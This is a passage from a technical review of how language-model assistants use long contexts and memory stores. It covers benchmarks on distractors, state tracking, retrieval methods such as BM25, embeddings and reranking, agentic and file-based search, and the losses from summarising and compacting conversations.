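On short inputs, the better models answered correctly even when the needle was not much like the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all the needles, but faster for the dissimilar ones. Each needle and question stayed the same at every length, so the difficulty of the pair can't explain the fall. The needle's position in the input made no notable difference, which suggests that fixing the position effects seen in earlier models does not fix this problem.

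The distractor experiment used a needle that closely matched the question, saying that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. As distractors, Chroma added sentences about a professor's best tip, the classmate's worst advice, and advice that the user had once thought was best but no longer did. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a memory system, the first kind of failure is less harmful because the user at least learns that something is missing.

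Chroma changed the filler in two further experiments. When it hid needles in essays by the programmer Paul Graham, models found those on an unrelated topic more easily than those that blended in. In a collection of research papers, the topic hardly mattered, and Chroma says that two collections are too few for a general conclusion. To the researchers' surprise, all 18 models did better when the filler's sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma doesn't know why. Past conversations are mostly coherent, so tests with jumbled filler may overstate how well models find things in them.

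Chroma also asked models to copy out a long run of one word with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among thousands of repetitions of "apple". All the models got worse as the run grew. This is weaker evidence about missed context, because the output grew along with the input. In another case of newer models doing worse, Claude Sonnet 3.5 outperformed the newer Claude models up to its maximum output length.

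The experiment closest to real memory used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Chroma kept 306 questions and gave each to the models twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but left a gap between them. The gap was widest for Claude models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse on full histories than older Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. For example, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings, Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

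Chroma built the short versions from the dataset's labels and then corrected them by hand. They are equivalent to the results of a perfect search, so the gap is the most that retrieval could gain on these questions. A real retriever would gain less because it would return some wrong passages.

### Whether length does harm by itself

In the LongMemEval comparison, the model reading the full history has to find the relevant parts and then reason about them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need to search in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put everything needed for a problem in one block at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays in between. They used problems that models normally handle well: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short pieces of code, and adding up three numbers from a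 list of fifty. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem and counted the recitation as correct only if every character matched.

With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. When the researchers replaced the filler essays with blank spaces, accuracy still fell on every task for both Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B. They also masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics.

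Masked filler can't draw attention away from the evidence, but it does change the distance between the evidence and the question, which rotary encoding represents. Another version of the experiment kept that distance constant by putting the spaces before the evidence, and scores fell by up to 20%. Those spaces were visible, so they could draw attention away from the evidence. "Length alone" is therefore a somewhat misleading description. The experiments point to distance and dilution, the same two causes as in simple lookup, and training on longer text can offset both.

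The recitation check is also limited, because a model that can repeat a problem when told to may not have fully consulted it when solving it. Du and colleagues checked recitation only on the two small models, because larger ones sometimes refused to recite. The larger models' scores also changed much less. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on the addition task. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points, while Gemini gained 6.2.

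The researchers tested a simple remedy in which the model copied out the relevant text, then received that text and the question in a new, short prompt. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a RULER task that draws on several documents. The method selects relevant text from a long input, much as a retriever selects it from a store, and it fails in the same way if the selection leaves something out.

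*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested newer models on inputs shortened either by cutting out the middle, whatever it contained, or by removing only text that the answer didn't depend on. The main test was BABILong, which scatters simple statements such as "Mary went to the kitchen" through up to 32,000 tokens of old books and asks where someone or something is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 240 questions.

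| Model | Full input | Quarter kept, middle removed | Quarter kept, facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Removing the middle of the input kept all the facts in fewer than 1% of cases, so the sharp drop in that column reflects lost information, not the effect of a shorter input. Studies that shorten inputs this way and conclude that models need long contexts have confused these two effects. When the facts were preserved, the two weaker models improved significantly and the two stronger ones barely changed. This is good evidence that irrelevant text harms stronger models less, at least at these lengths. It also implies that a perfect retriever would help stronger models less.

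Arjmandi explains the flat results for Opus and GPT-5.5 as a ceiling effect. That fits GPT-5.5, but Opus missed more than a quarter of the answers, mostly on questions that combine facts. On questions that need one fact, Opus scored at least 95% at 32,000 tokens. Other questions need two facts. To say where the milk is, for example, the model must connect "John picked up the milk" with "John went to the garden". Opus answered 90% of these correctly with no filler, but only 35–40% with 32,000 tokens of it. Removing three-quarters of the input while keeping every fact didn't help, perhaps because the remaining 8,000 tokens were enough to lower its accuracy. Each of these figures comes from only 20 questions, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

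Part of GPT-5.5's lead may come from the set-up. Arjmandi let it write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, because its reasoning counts towards the limit, but limited the Claude models to 256. On GraphWalks, with inputs of around 68,000 tokens, removing irrelevant links did not significantly change the performance of any of the four models. Their errors on this task seem to come from following the links rather than from the irrelevant material, so better retrieval would not fix them.

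### Facts that change

A store that keeps a user's history will hold several versions of some facts. In November 2026, the non-profit research institute Ai2 released *StateBench* (2026), a test of how well models keep track of facts that change. Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife shortly before a murder, and the reader has to remember who has it. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026), sorts changes into four kinds and tests Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on each.

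| Kind of change | In code | In a booking | Result for the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | "Dinner is at eight" | Strong |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | "Make it nine" | Strong |
| Changed relative to the old value | x = x + 5 | "Half an hour earlier" | Down to guessing at 10,000–64,000 tokens |
| Swapped | x, y = y, x | "Swap Friday and Saturday" | Down to guessing at 10,000–64,000 tokens |

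The researchers generated all four versions of each problem from the same sequence, with the same number of variables and the changes in the same places, so the versions differ only in the kind of change. When a value is overwritten, the model only has to look up the latest statement. With swaps, missing an early change can make the final answer wrong even if the model reads everything after it carefully.

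Stronger models clearly do better on overwritten values. Open models with 7 billion parameters scored about 90% and declined noticeably on inputs longer than those in most of their training, while the four frontier models continued to do well. Much of what an assistant stores about a person is of this kind, such as an address, an employer or a diet. Account balances, stock levels and seating plans involve the other kinds, on which the frontier models also failed at lengths that fill only a small part of their context windows. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which might stay accurate at longer lengths.

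Training may not be the only cause of these failures. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces a word. Petty and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer can track relative changes over inputs of any length but, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, can't do the same for every problem with swaps. When they trained small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, the transformers did not fully learn swaps. Gated DeltaNet, a design that carries a running state from one token to the next, learned them completely, and one variant kept working up to roughly ten times the training length. So changing the architecture might fix failures that more data would not.

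A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, although the frontier models in the test could reason before answering and still failed on long sequences. A model can also hand the work to a program. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a simple rule picked out which pair each line swapped, and ordinary code applied the swaps. This method solved all 15 test documents and took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. But the documents had a fixed format, which real conversations lack. In a conversation, a language model would still have to recognise that "let's do it the other way round" means a swap, and better models should help with that.

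Wording also affects the results. Open models did much better on the same changes when they were written as short sentences about magic numbers than when they were written as spreadsheet instructions. *LEAPS* (2026) uses more natural material. It shows a model some files from a software project and a series of programmers' edits to them, then asks for the final version of a few lines. Coding agents need this skill constantly because the history they work from is full of outdated versions.

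### Answers that need every item

Counting the guests who have dropped out is a different problem, because no single passage contains the answer and nearly all of them matter. Oolong (Bertsch et al., 2025) tests this with questions such as which label is most common among the items in the input. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50%, although each could find a single stated fact at that length.

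Arjmandi ran Oolong's counting questions on three newer Claude models, with inputs of 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. Every item affects the answer, so Arjmandi could not shorten the input by removing irrelevant text, and instead deleted items and recalculated the correct answer for those that remained. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length changed accuracy by between −5.5 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The results were similar for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with no sign that length hurt the stronger models less. But the models had only 128 tokens to answer, too few to go through a long list item by item, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would perform with room to work or with a program to do the counting.

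Aggregation is also where a retriever that returns the ten best matches helps least. If 14 guests have written to cancel, at least four of the messages never reach the model, and nothing in the ten it receives indicates that there are more.

### Training gaps and unstated goals

An optimist can reply that all these weaknesses are gaps in training. Exact lookup tasks were easy to generate and score, so developers worked on exact lookup and improved it. They can do the same for loose associations, distractors and counting. Several results support this view. GPT-4.1 did better on NoLiMa than GPT-4o, stronger models gained less when Arjmandi removed irrelevant text, and Tencent's experiments with Hunyuan showed that training on long documents reduces dilution. For tasks the model still does poorly, such as following long chains of swaps, it can write code.

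This reply is weakened by the fact that every one of these tests has an answer that follows from the text and general knowledge, such as that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki, and doesn't depend on who is asking. In a personal memory, whether a fact is relevant often depends on what the user is trying to do, which the text may never state. Test designers sometimes remove this difficulty on purpose, so that they can test tracking without also testing whether the system can work out how facts are connected. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) spells out how its facts depend on one another, with lines such as "Since we have 1600 annotators, we'll need 5 external annotators". A real project manager might report that the team had shrunk and never mention the external contract.

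Many unstated goals are easy to guess. Ai2's *XYBench* contains 8,115 questions that rest on a misconception, such as how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. The person wants the frosting to stay on, and it slides off because the cupcakes are still too warm. A model that knows more about baking and people should be better at recognising this. The comparison by Feng and colleagues suggests that more capable models also make better use of memory, since stronger models acted on more of the preferences they could recall.

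Other goals can't be inferred from the text, however good the reader. Suppose a user mentions in March that they are running a marathon on Sunday 10 May, and in May asks for a late table on the Saturday, with matching wines. They may have forgotten the date, dropped out of the race or decided not to care. If 70% of users with exactly this history would want a reminder and 30% would find it irritating, a model that always gives one is wrong 30% of the time, and no rule based on the same text can do better:

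lowest possible error = 1 − P(most likely goal | text)

Greater capability can bring a model closer to this floor, but going below it takes more information. A stored message about an injured knee would change the odds, as would asking whether the race is still on, though the user would then have an extra question to answer. The argument from unstated goals is therefore a reason to save more of what users say about their plans, and to prefer a model that asks when the stakes justify it.

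Benchmarks can't measure how often such cases arise, because their designers decide in advance which facts should matter. Feng and colleagues counted every failure to act on a preference as an error. That is reasonable for a peanut allergy, but in the marathon example, two users with identical histories could judge the same reply differently.

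## Searching a memory store

The tests so far put the relevant text in the model's context window. In a memory layer, the retriever first has to pick that text out of a much larger store, and if it leaves out the allergy, the model can't use it, however well it reads. A better model may still help by writing the queries and deciding whether to search again.

### From a query to a few notes

Software has to prepare the store before anyone can search it. It cuts long texts into chunks, because a single embedding, or vector, of a whole conversation would blur its contents together. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that cuts each document into passages of up to 1,024 tokens and starts a new passage every 768 tokens. Neighbouring passages therefore share 256 tokens, so a sentence near a boundary is less likely to lose its context. An embedding model computes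 a vector for each passage, and the software keeps the vectors in an index.

When a query arrives, the same model embeds it, and the software compares the query's vector q with each stored vector d by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The retriever sorts the items by similarity and returns the first k of them.

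Keyword search ranks items by the words they share with the query. In BM25, the standard method, each query word adds this much to an item's score:

rarity × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the item, and L is the item's length divided by the average length. k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how much long items are penalized. A BM25 search for "EpiPen" will find every note that contains the word, but a search for "allergy" will miss a note that mentions only "EpiPen". Embeddings can often match the two, but they are less dependable for exact names and numbers, so many systems combine BM25 with embeddings.

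A reranker then compares the query with a shorter list of candidates more closely. In Vuong and colleagues' system, the embedding search picks 300 passages and the reranker keeps ten. Their reranker has a separate vector for every token. For each token in the query, it finds the best match anywhere in the passage, and it adds up those best scores:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

The hᵢ are the vectors of the query's tokens and the vⱼ those of the passage's tokens. Reranking can move a passage from 200th place to first, but it can't move up one that came 301st, because it only covers the top 300.

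Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for four on Friday, and the retriever returns three notes. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Rank | Note | Similarity | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booked a table-tennis table last Friday | 0.71 | No |
| 2 | Once queued an hour for a table at a ramen bar | 0.66 | No |
| 3 | Works until eight on Fridays | 0.58 | Yes |
| 4 | Deathly allergic to peanuts | 0.41 | Yes |
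| 5 | Has a sister in Leeds | 0.22 | No |

Recall at k measures how much of the relevant material the retriever returned:

recall@k = relevant items among the first k / all relevant items in the store

Recall at 3 is 50% here, and recall at 4 would be 100%. The assistant learns about the working hours and books a satay restaurant for nine o'clock. A better reader wouldn't help unless it asked about allergies, because nothing in its context window mentions peanuts.

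*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) reports a small test of agents built on four GPT-5-class models. The agents saved details of a trip in a memory store, which grew to as many as 17 items, and later ran one search that returned eight of them. They recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of five facts on average, depending on the model. Every fact they missed was in the store but not among the eight items returned. Duplicate notes had taken up places in the results, and when the software blocked duplicates, the same models averaged between 4.8 and 5.0.

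Returning more items (a higher k) would be enough to fix this in a store of 17 notes. In a large store, it also brings in more distractors, which the weaker readers in the previous section handled badly.

### What a single vector can't represent

Embedding models improve too, so one might expect larger ones to put the allergy in the top three. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that there is a limit to what an embedding of a given length can do. Suppose a store holds n items and users may want any combination of k of them. For every combination, some query vector must score all k wanted items above all the others, with a gap of at least 2γ. If all the vectors have length 1, each needs at least this many numbers:

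d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The proof counts how many queries fit in the available space. Take two different combinations, and pick an item A found only in the first and an item B found only in the second. The query for the first combination must score A above B by 2γ, and the query for the second must score B above A by 2γ. Queries that lie close together give similar scores, so these two must be at least 2γ apart.

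The balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it can hold at most that many. Each combination has its own ball, which gives the formula.

When γ is 0.1, a store of a million items needs at least 52 numbers per vector if k is 10, 425 if k is 100 and 3,296 if k is 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and large search engines usually cut theirs to fewer than 1,000. The theorem therefore hardly limits an assistant that fetches ten notes. It matters more when hundreds of items are relevant, as in a request for every message about a merger. The theorem also assumes that every combination of items must be retrievable, including many that no user will ever want.

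Weller and colleagues then built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real models on many combinations of documents. It contains 50,000 documents, each a short description of an invented person and what they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct documents from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. Although the questions are simple, single-vector models had difficulty placing even 20% of the correct documents in the first 100 results. When the researchers removed everything except the 46 documents, the models still couldn't reliably place both correct ones in the first 20.

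The theorem doesn't explain that second failure. For pairs from 46 documents, the formula requires only three numbers per vector. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, 12 numbers were enough. The models they tested used between 1,024 and 4,096. LIMIT therefore shows mainly that current embedding models use their vectors far less well than they could. More training examples of the same kind may not help much, though, since fine-tuning one model on similar questions raised its recall at 10 only to 2.8%.

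Other kinds of retriever partly escape the limit. BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because it effectively has a separate dimension for every word. But when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the Qwen3 embedding model. A retriever with one vector per token, like Vuong and colleagues' reranker, did much better than the single-vector models but did not come close to solving the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once. This supports the case for better readers, but it depends on the whole collection fitting in the context window. As a reranker for a large store, Gemini would receive only what an earlier search had returned.

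### Varying the model and the retriever separately

Ordinary web-search benchmarks can't show whether a system failed because of its model or its search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having every system search the same documents. It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp and a collection of 100,195 web pages, which includes supporting documents for each question (6.1 on average, checked by people) and many distractors. In the main experiment, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with BM25 and with a strong embedding model, Qwen3-Embed-8B.

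| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |

When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions. The same model scored as low as 14.6% depending on what it was given. This is strong evidence that retrieval, not reading, was limiting its score.

GPT-5 with the weak retriever beat GPT-4.1 with the strong one by 20 points. GPT-4.1 could already read the supporting documents well, so most of GPT-5's advantage probably came from finding more of them. With BM25, GPT-5 made 23 searches per question and found 61.7% of the supporting documents, while GPT-4.1 made 10 and found 16.4%.

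The wording of the queries made much of the difference. When Chen and colleagues used the full text of each question as a single BM25 query, the first 100 results contained 4.7% of the supporting documents. With the same retriever, GPT-5's 23 searches returned at most about 115 results, but these contained 13 times as much of the evidence. So a stronger model can raise the "returned" factor in the chain from the first section without any change to the retriever, as long as the model writes the queries.

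Later results suggest that the original test also underrated keyword search. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, point out that BM25's default settings suit short texts, while these documents average more than 5,000 words. They raised k₁ from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1. With the new settings, ten mentions of a word in a document of average length counted 7.4 times as much as one mention, up from 1.7 times. The change raised GPT-5.4's score on a sample of 100 questions from 64% to 82%.

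The team also let the model page through up to 1,000 results from each search. On the full set, GPT-5 scored 74.6% with these changes, compared with 58.3% for the original BM25 run under the same grading. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%.

Hsu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the supporting documents. This figure counts any document in the 1,000 results, though the model at first sees only five of them. The excerpts that reached the model covered 73.6% of the supporting documents. With GPT-5.4, extending the list from 5 results to 1,000 raised the share returned from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the model looked at never rose above 74.7%. A long list leaves part of the selection to the model instead of the retriever, because the model has to choose how far down to read.

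The best BrowseComp-Plus result in these studies combines a strong model with a strong retriever. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Vuong and colleagues' system, which uses embedding search, reranking and short extracts. The same model scored 84.7% and 91.5% in two setups that used the same passage index but different surrounding software.

Larger collections are harder to search. The system did score higher on a set of questions over 553 million web documents (68.4%) than on another over 6 million Wikipedia articles (51.3%), but the questions were different, so size alone may not explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues kept the questions the same and made the collection nearly a hundred times larger, the share of supporting documents in Qwen3-Embed-8B's first 1,000 results fell from 76.7% to 64.2%.

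Scores on these questions also overstate how well models search, because models already know some of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without search tools. On new questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools. Scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though people needed about the same effort for both sets. A private memory store resembles the new set, because models did not learn its contents, such as a user's allergies, in training.

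### Searching more than once

Agentic search is search in which the model writes queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. If each search finds a given note with probability r, and the searches fail independently, then m searches find it with probability

1 − (1 − r)^m

Search failures are rarely independent. Suppose instead that 20% of the relevant notes don't match any query the model is likely to write, and that each search has a 75% chance of finding each of the others. The first search still finds 60% of the relevant notes on average (0.8 × 0.75), but later searches add much less than they would if failures were independent.

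| Searches | Recall if failures are independent | Recall if 20% of notes are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% |

In the restaurant example, "dinner on Friday", "favourite restaurants" and "where to eat with friends" could all miss the allergy because none of them is about health. A hundred more queries of that kind would not help, but "allergies" would probably find it on the first try. A stronger model raises the 80% ceiling only if it generates a different kind of query.

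The model can also give the retriever more information about what it needs. Vuong and colleagues expand the query with the reasoning the model wrote just before searching. If the model has written that it should check whether any guests can't eat something, the embedding of the expanded query will lie closer to the note about peanuts, even if the original query mentions only a restaurant.

Models don't always change their approach when a search fails. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents often just rephrased the failed query, and that more than half of all queries came from the model's own guesses rather than anything it had read. When the supporting documents were removed from the collection, so that searching could no longer confirm a guess, the average score of six models fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% they achieved without searching. The models had abandoned many correct answers after failing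 to find support for them. An assistant that finds nothing in its memory about a user's allergies could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the user has none.

Hsu and colleagues found that two frontier models recover differently from a bad guess. In their example, a model searching for a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside might first try Ichiran, a well-known chain. When Ichiran doesn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tends to drop it and return to the clues, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 tends to keep searching for more about it. Opus made 9 tool calls per question and scored 69.8%, while GPT-5.5 made 19 and scored 83.1%.

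Making more calls doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made 41 calls per question, and its searches found more of the supporting documents than Opus's did (94.1% against 81.2%), yet it answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly. Opus answered more accurately despite searching less thoroughly, so designers who expect a more capable model to search more thoroughly have reason to check.

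To search again, a model must notice that something is missing or wrong. A top-k search makes this difficult, since it returns k items whether or not the right one is among them. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers placed a single misleading page at the top of the search results. Accuracy dropped sharply in all six frontier models. GPT-5 was free to make many more tool calls, but its average rose only from 6.45 to 6.61.

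### Letting the model search the files

Many coding agents now search a project's files with ordinary command-line tools instead of using an embedding index. The basic one is grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. An agent can search for a function's name, read the lines around each match, and then search for something it finds there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in tool of this kind.

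Li, Zhang and colleagues built two such agents for searching documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), their paper, gives several reasons for preferring this approach. Nobody has to build an index or update it when files change. The model can require an exact phrase, or combine several weak clues in one command. And a top-k list may discard evidence before the model can judge it, whereas file search keeps the whole collection available.

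In a test on the BrowseComp-Plus collection, an agent using Qwen3-Embed-8B scored 69.0% and an agent searching the files scored 80.0%. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the file-searching agent ran inside Claude Code, which manages long tasks better than the benchmark's standard loop. Some of the 11-point difference may have come from that.

A second experiment reduces this worry. In a minimal harness, the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 73% on 100 questions with file search, and 61% when it could use only grep and a file reader. The same model scored 45% with the embedding retriever and 32% with BM25. However, the embedding retriever beat BM25 in the standard loop, where BM25 probably ran with the default settings that Hsu and colleagues found so harmful. Neither baseline had a reranker.

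File search did better because the agent made better use of the documents it found, looking inside them for names and dates to search for next. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, it found an average of 28% of the documents containing the answers, compared with 57% for the embedding retriever. Of the 176 questions that only the file-searching Sonnet agent got right, the embedding agent had retrieved at least one of the key documents for 142.

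How well file search works depends heavily on the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated pages, the Sonnet agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, it scored 37.5%, and a fifth of the runs hit the limit on tool calls. One person's notes would rarely come near that size, so file search suits a personal memory well. In a company's archive, an index would have to narrow the search first.

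In Du's equations for the memory loop, file search moves most of the retrieval from the function R to the model π, so retrieval should improve when the model does. The model has to supply the associations that an embedding would otherwise provide. If the only note about the allergy mentions an EpiPen and a satay in Leeds, a search for "allergy" will find nothing. The model must think to search for "EpiPen", and a model that knows more about allergies has more such words to try.

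### Realising that a search is needed

None of this helps if the model never searches. BrowseComp questions are so obscure that any sensible agent will search for evidence, but a request to book a table gives an assistant no obvious reason to search its memory.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured this decision for web search. They wrote 200 questions about details in news stories from November 2025, which the models couldn't have learned in training, and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast mostly decided correctly, searching on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on just 20% of the news questions, although it was right in 38 of the 39 cases when it did. It often replied that it didn't have enough information, even though it could have searched for it.

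The comparison can't show whether stronger models are better at deciding when to search. The models were small, fast ones from 2025, and they didn't all receive the same instructions. Mistral Small was told to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received that prompt because of a fault in the set-up.

Models scored higher when a question hinted at time, a finding that is more relevant to memory. More than half of the news questions contained such a hint, such as a year or the word "recent". The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1, adding points when it searched and answered correctly and subtracting them when it failed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a time hint and about 0.58 on those without. Requests that depend on memory can contain a similar hint, as in "What did I say about restaurants last month?",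 but some, such as "Book a table for four", have none.

In tests closer to memory, many failures also happen before the model finds the right item. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), an agent has to work out which item a person is referring to in conversation and find it with search tools. Among the stronger models, 70–92% of failures happened before the right item had appeared in any result. Once it had appeared, these models chose it correctly 87–91% of the time. Several agents stopped making progress after a few tool calls, while Gemini 3 Flash did better overall by exploring more widely. Being better at recognising the right item could therefore have prevented only a minority of the stronger models' failures, and searching for longer could have prevented more.

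Instructions can make a model search its memory store more often. *MemCog* (2026) describes an assistant that searches its stored memories in several steps and is instructed to consider what might be worth recalling even if the user hasn't asked. With those instructions, the first five memories it retrieved included 59.5% of the relevant ones. With the same store and model but without the instructions, the share was 44.9%. At least some of the problem therefore comes from the model's default behavior, which designers can change without waiting for a better model.

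Alternatively, the software can search on every request, so the model doesn't have to decide when to search. Khan and Lipizzi tried this with a rule that checked the store before each action to see whether the agent had already done it. With a fast store, the agent repeated none of 12 actions. When the store was too slow for the check to finish in time, the agent repeated an average of 7.2 of them.

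Automatically delivering whatever seems similar to the current request works less well than that check, which looks for one specific thing. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tracked individual memories in 8,000 runs of coding agents with three memory systems. Most of the memories delivered were irrelevant, and the agents left 51–80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. The agents solved almost exactly as many tasks as they did without any memory. Leaving some relevant memories unused was harmless, because in two of the systems most deliveries repeated something the agent could already see.

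Extra memories can make an assistant worse at stepping in at the right moment. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tested assistants that have to offer help without being asked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with an ordinary retrieval memory than with no memory. The paper's own system keeps a list of intentions, each linked to the circumstances in which it should come up, and it scored highest with all three models tested. For the diner with the allergy, such a system would store "mention the peanut allergy when booking a restaurant" alongside the fact itself. The later request then has to match "booking a restaurant", which is much easier than matching "peanuts".

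This works only if someone foresees the occasion when saving the note. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) leaves the decision until later by adding a second model, a memory agent, that follows the main agent's work and at each step either sends a short reminder or sends nothing. The main agent no longer has to decide to search, but the memory agent has to recognise when a note matters, for example that an old remark about peanuts is important for a booking for four. A more capable model should be better at that, provided the remark is still in the store.

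## Saving, summarising and updating memories

An assistant can use an old remark about peanuts only if something saved it. A search starts from a request, but software has to save memories before anyone knows what the user will ask. The software or the model therefore has to guess, from the conversation alone, which parts will matter.

Suppose a user called Ana uses an assistant to plan her grandfather's birthday dinner. She compares three restaurants, rules out the Korean one because it is so loud that his hearing aid is useless there, and books an Italian one. The software saves this summary: "Booked an Italian restaurant for six on 14 June for grandfather's birthday. Preferred it to the Korean and Spanish options." The summary is accurate and would be enough to change the booking or add a guest. In October, Ana asks for somewhere to take her grandfather for lunch. The summary doesn't mention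 the noise, and it suggests that he likes Italian food.

*KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. A summary leaves things out, so two different histories can produce the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

A summary can't be used to answer a later question that depends on a difference it leaves out. Ana's summary, for example, would fit equally well if the Korean restaurant had been full.

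A more capable model can better predict what will matter, but only up to a point. As an invented example, suppose a conversation contains 200 details and the summary has room for 20. Ten details each have a 30% chance of being needed later, and the other 190 each have a 2% chance. On average, 6.8 details will be needed (10 × 0.30 + 190 × 0.02). A summariser that picks at random keeps 10% of those on average. One that estimates every probability correctly keeps the ten likely details and ten of the others, which covers an average of 3.2 of the 6.8, or 47%, the most any model can achieve without more room.

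### Four ways to save a conversation

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary when the context window fills up. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The software counts tokens as the session goes on and asks the model to summarise the work so far when they reach a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window. It then clears the window and continues from the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex cuts the number of tokens by 90–99%.

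*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session. Each summary builds on the last, so losses accumulate. The model also has to read the whole history to summarise it, which brings back the problems of long inputs. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* says that a model compressing 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the full history and writes short, inconsistent summaries. Models that read long inputs better should lose less this way.

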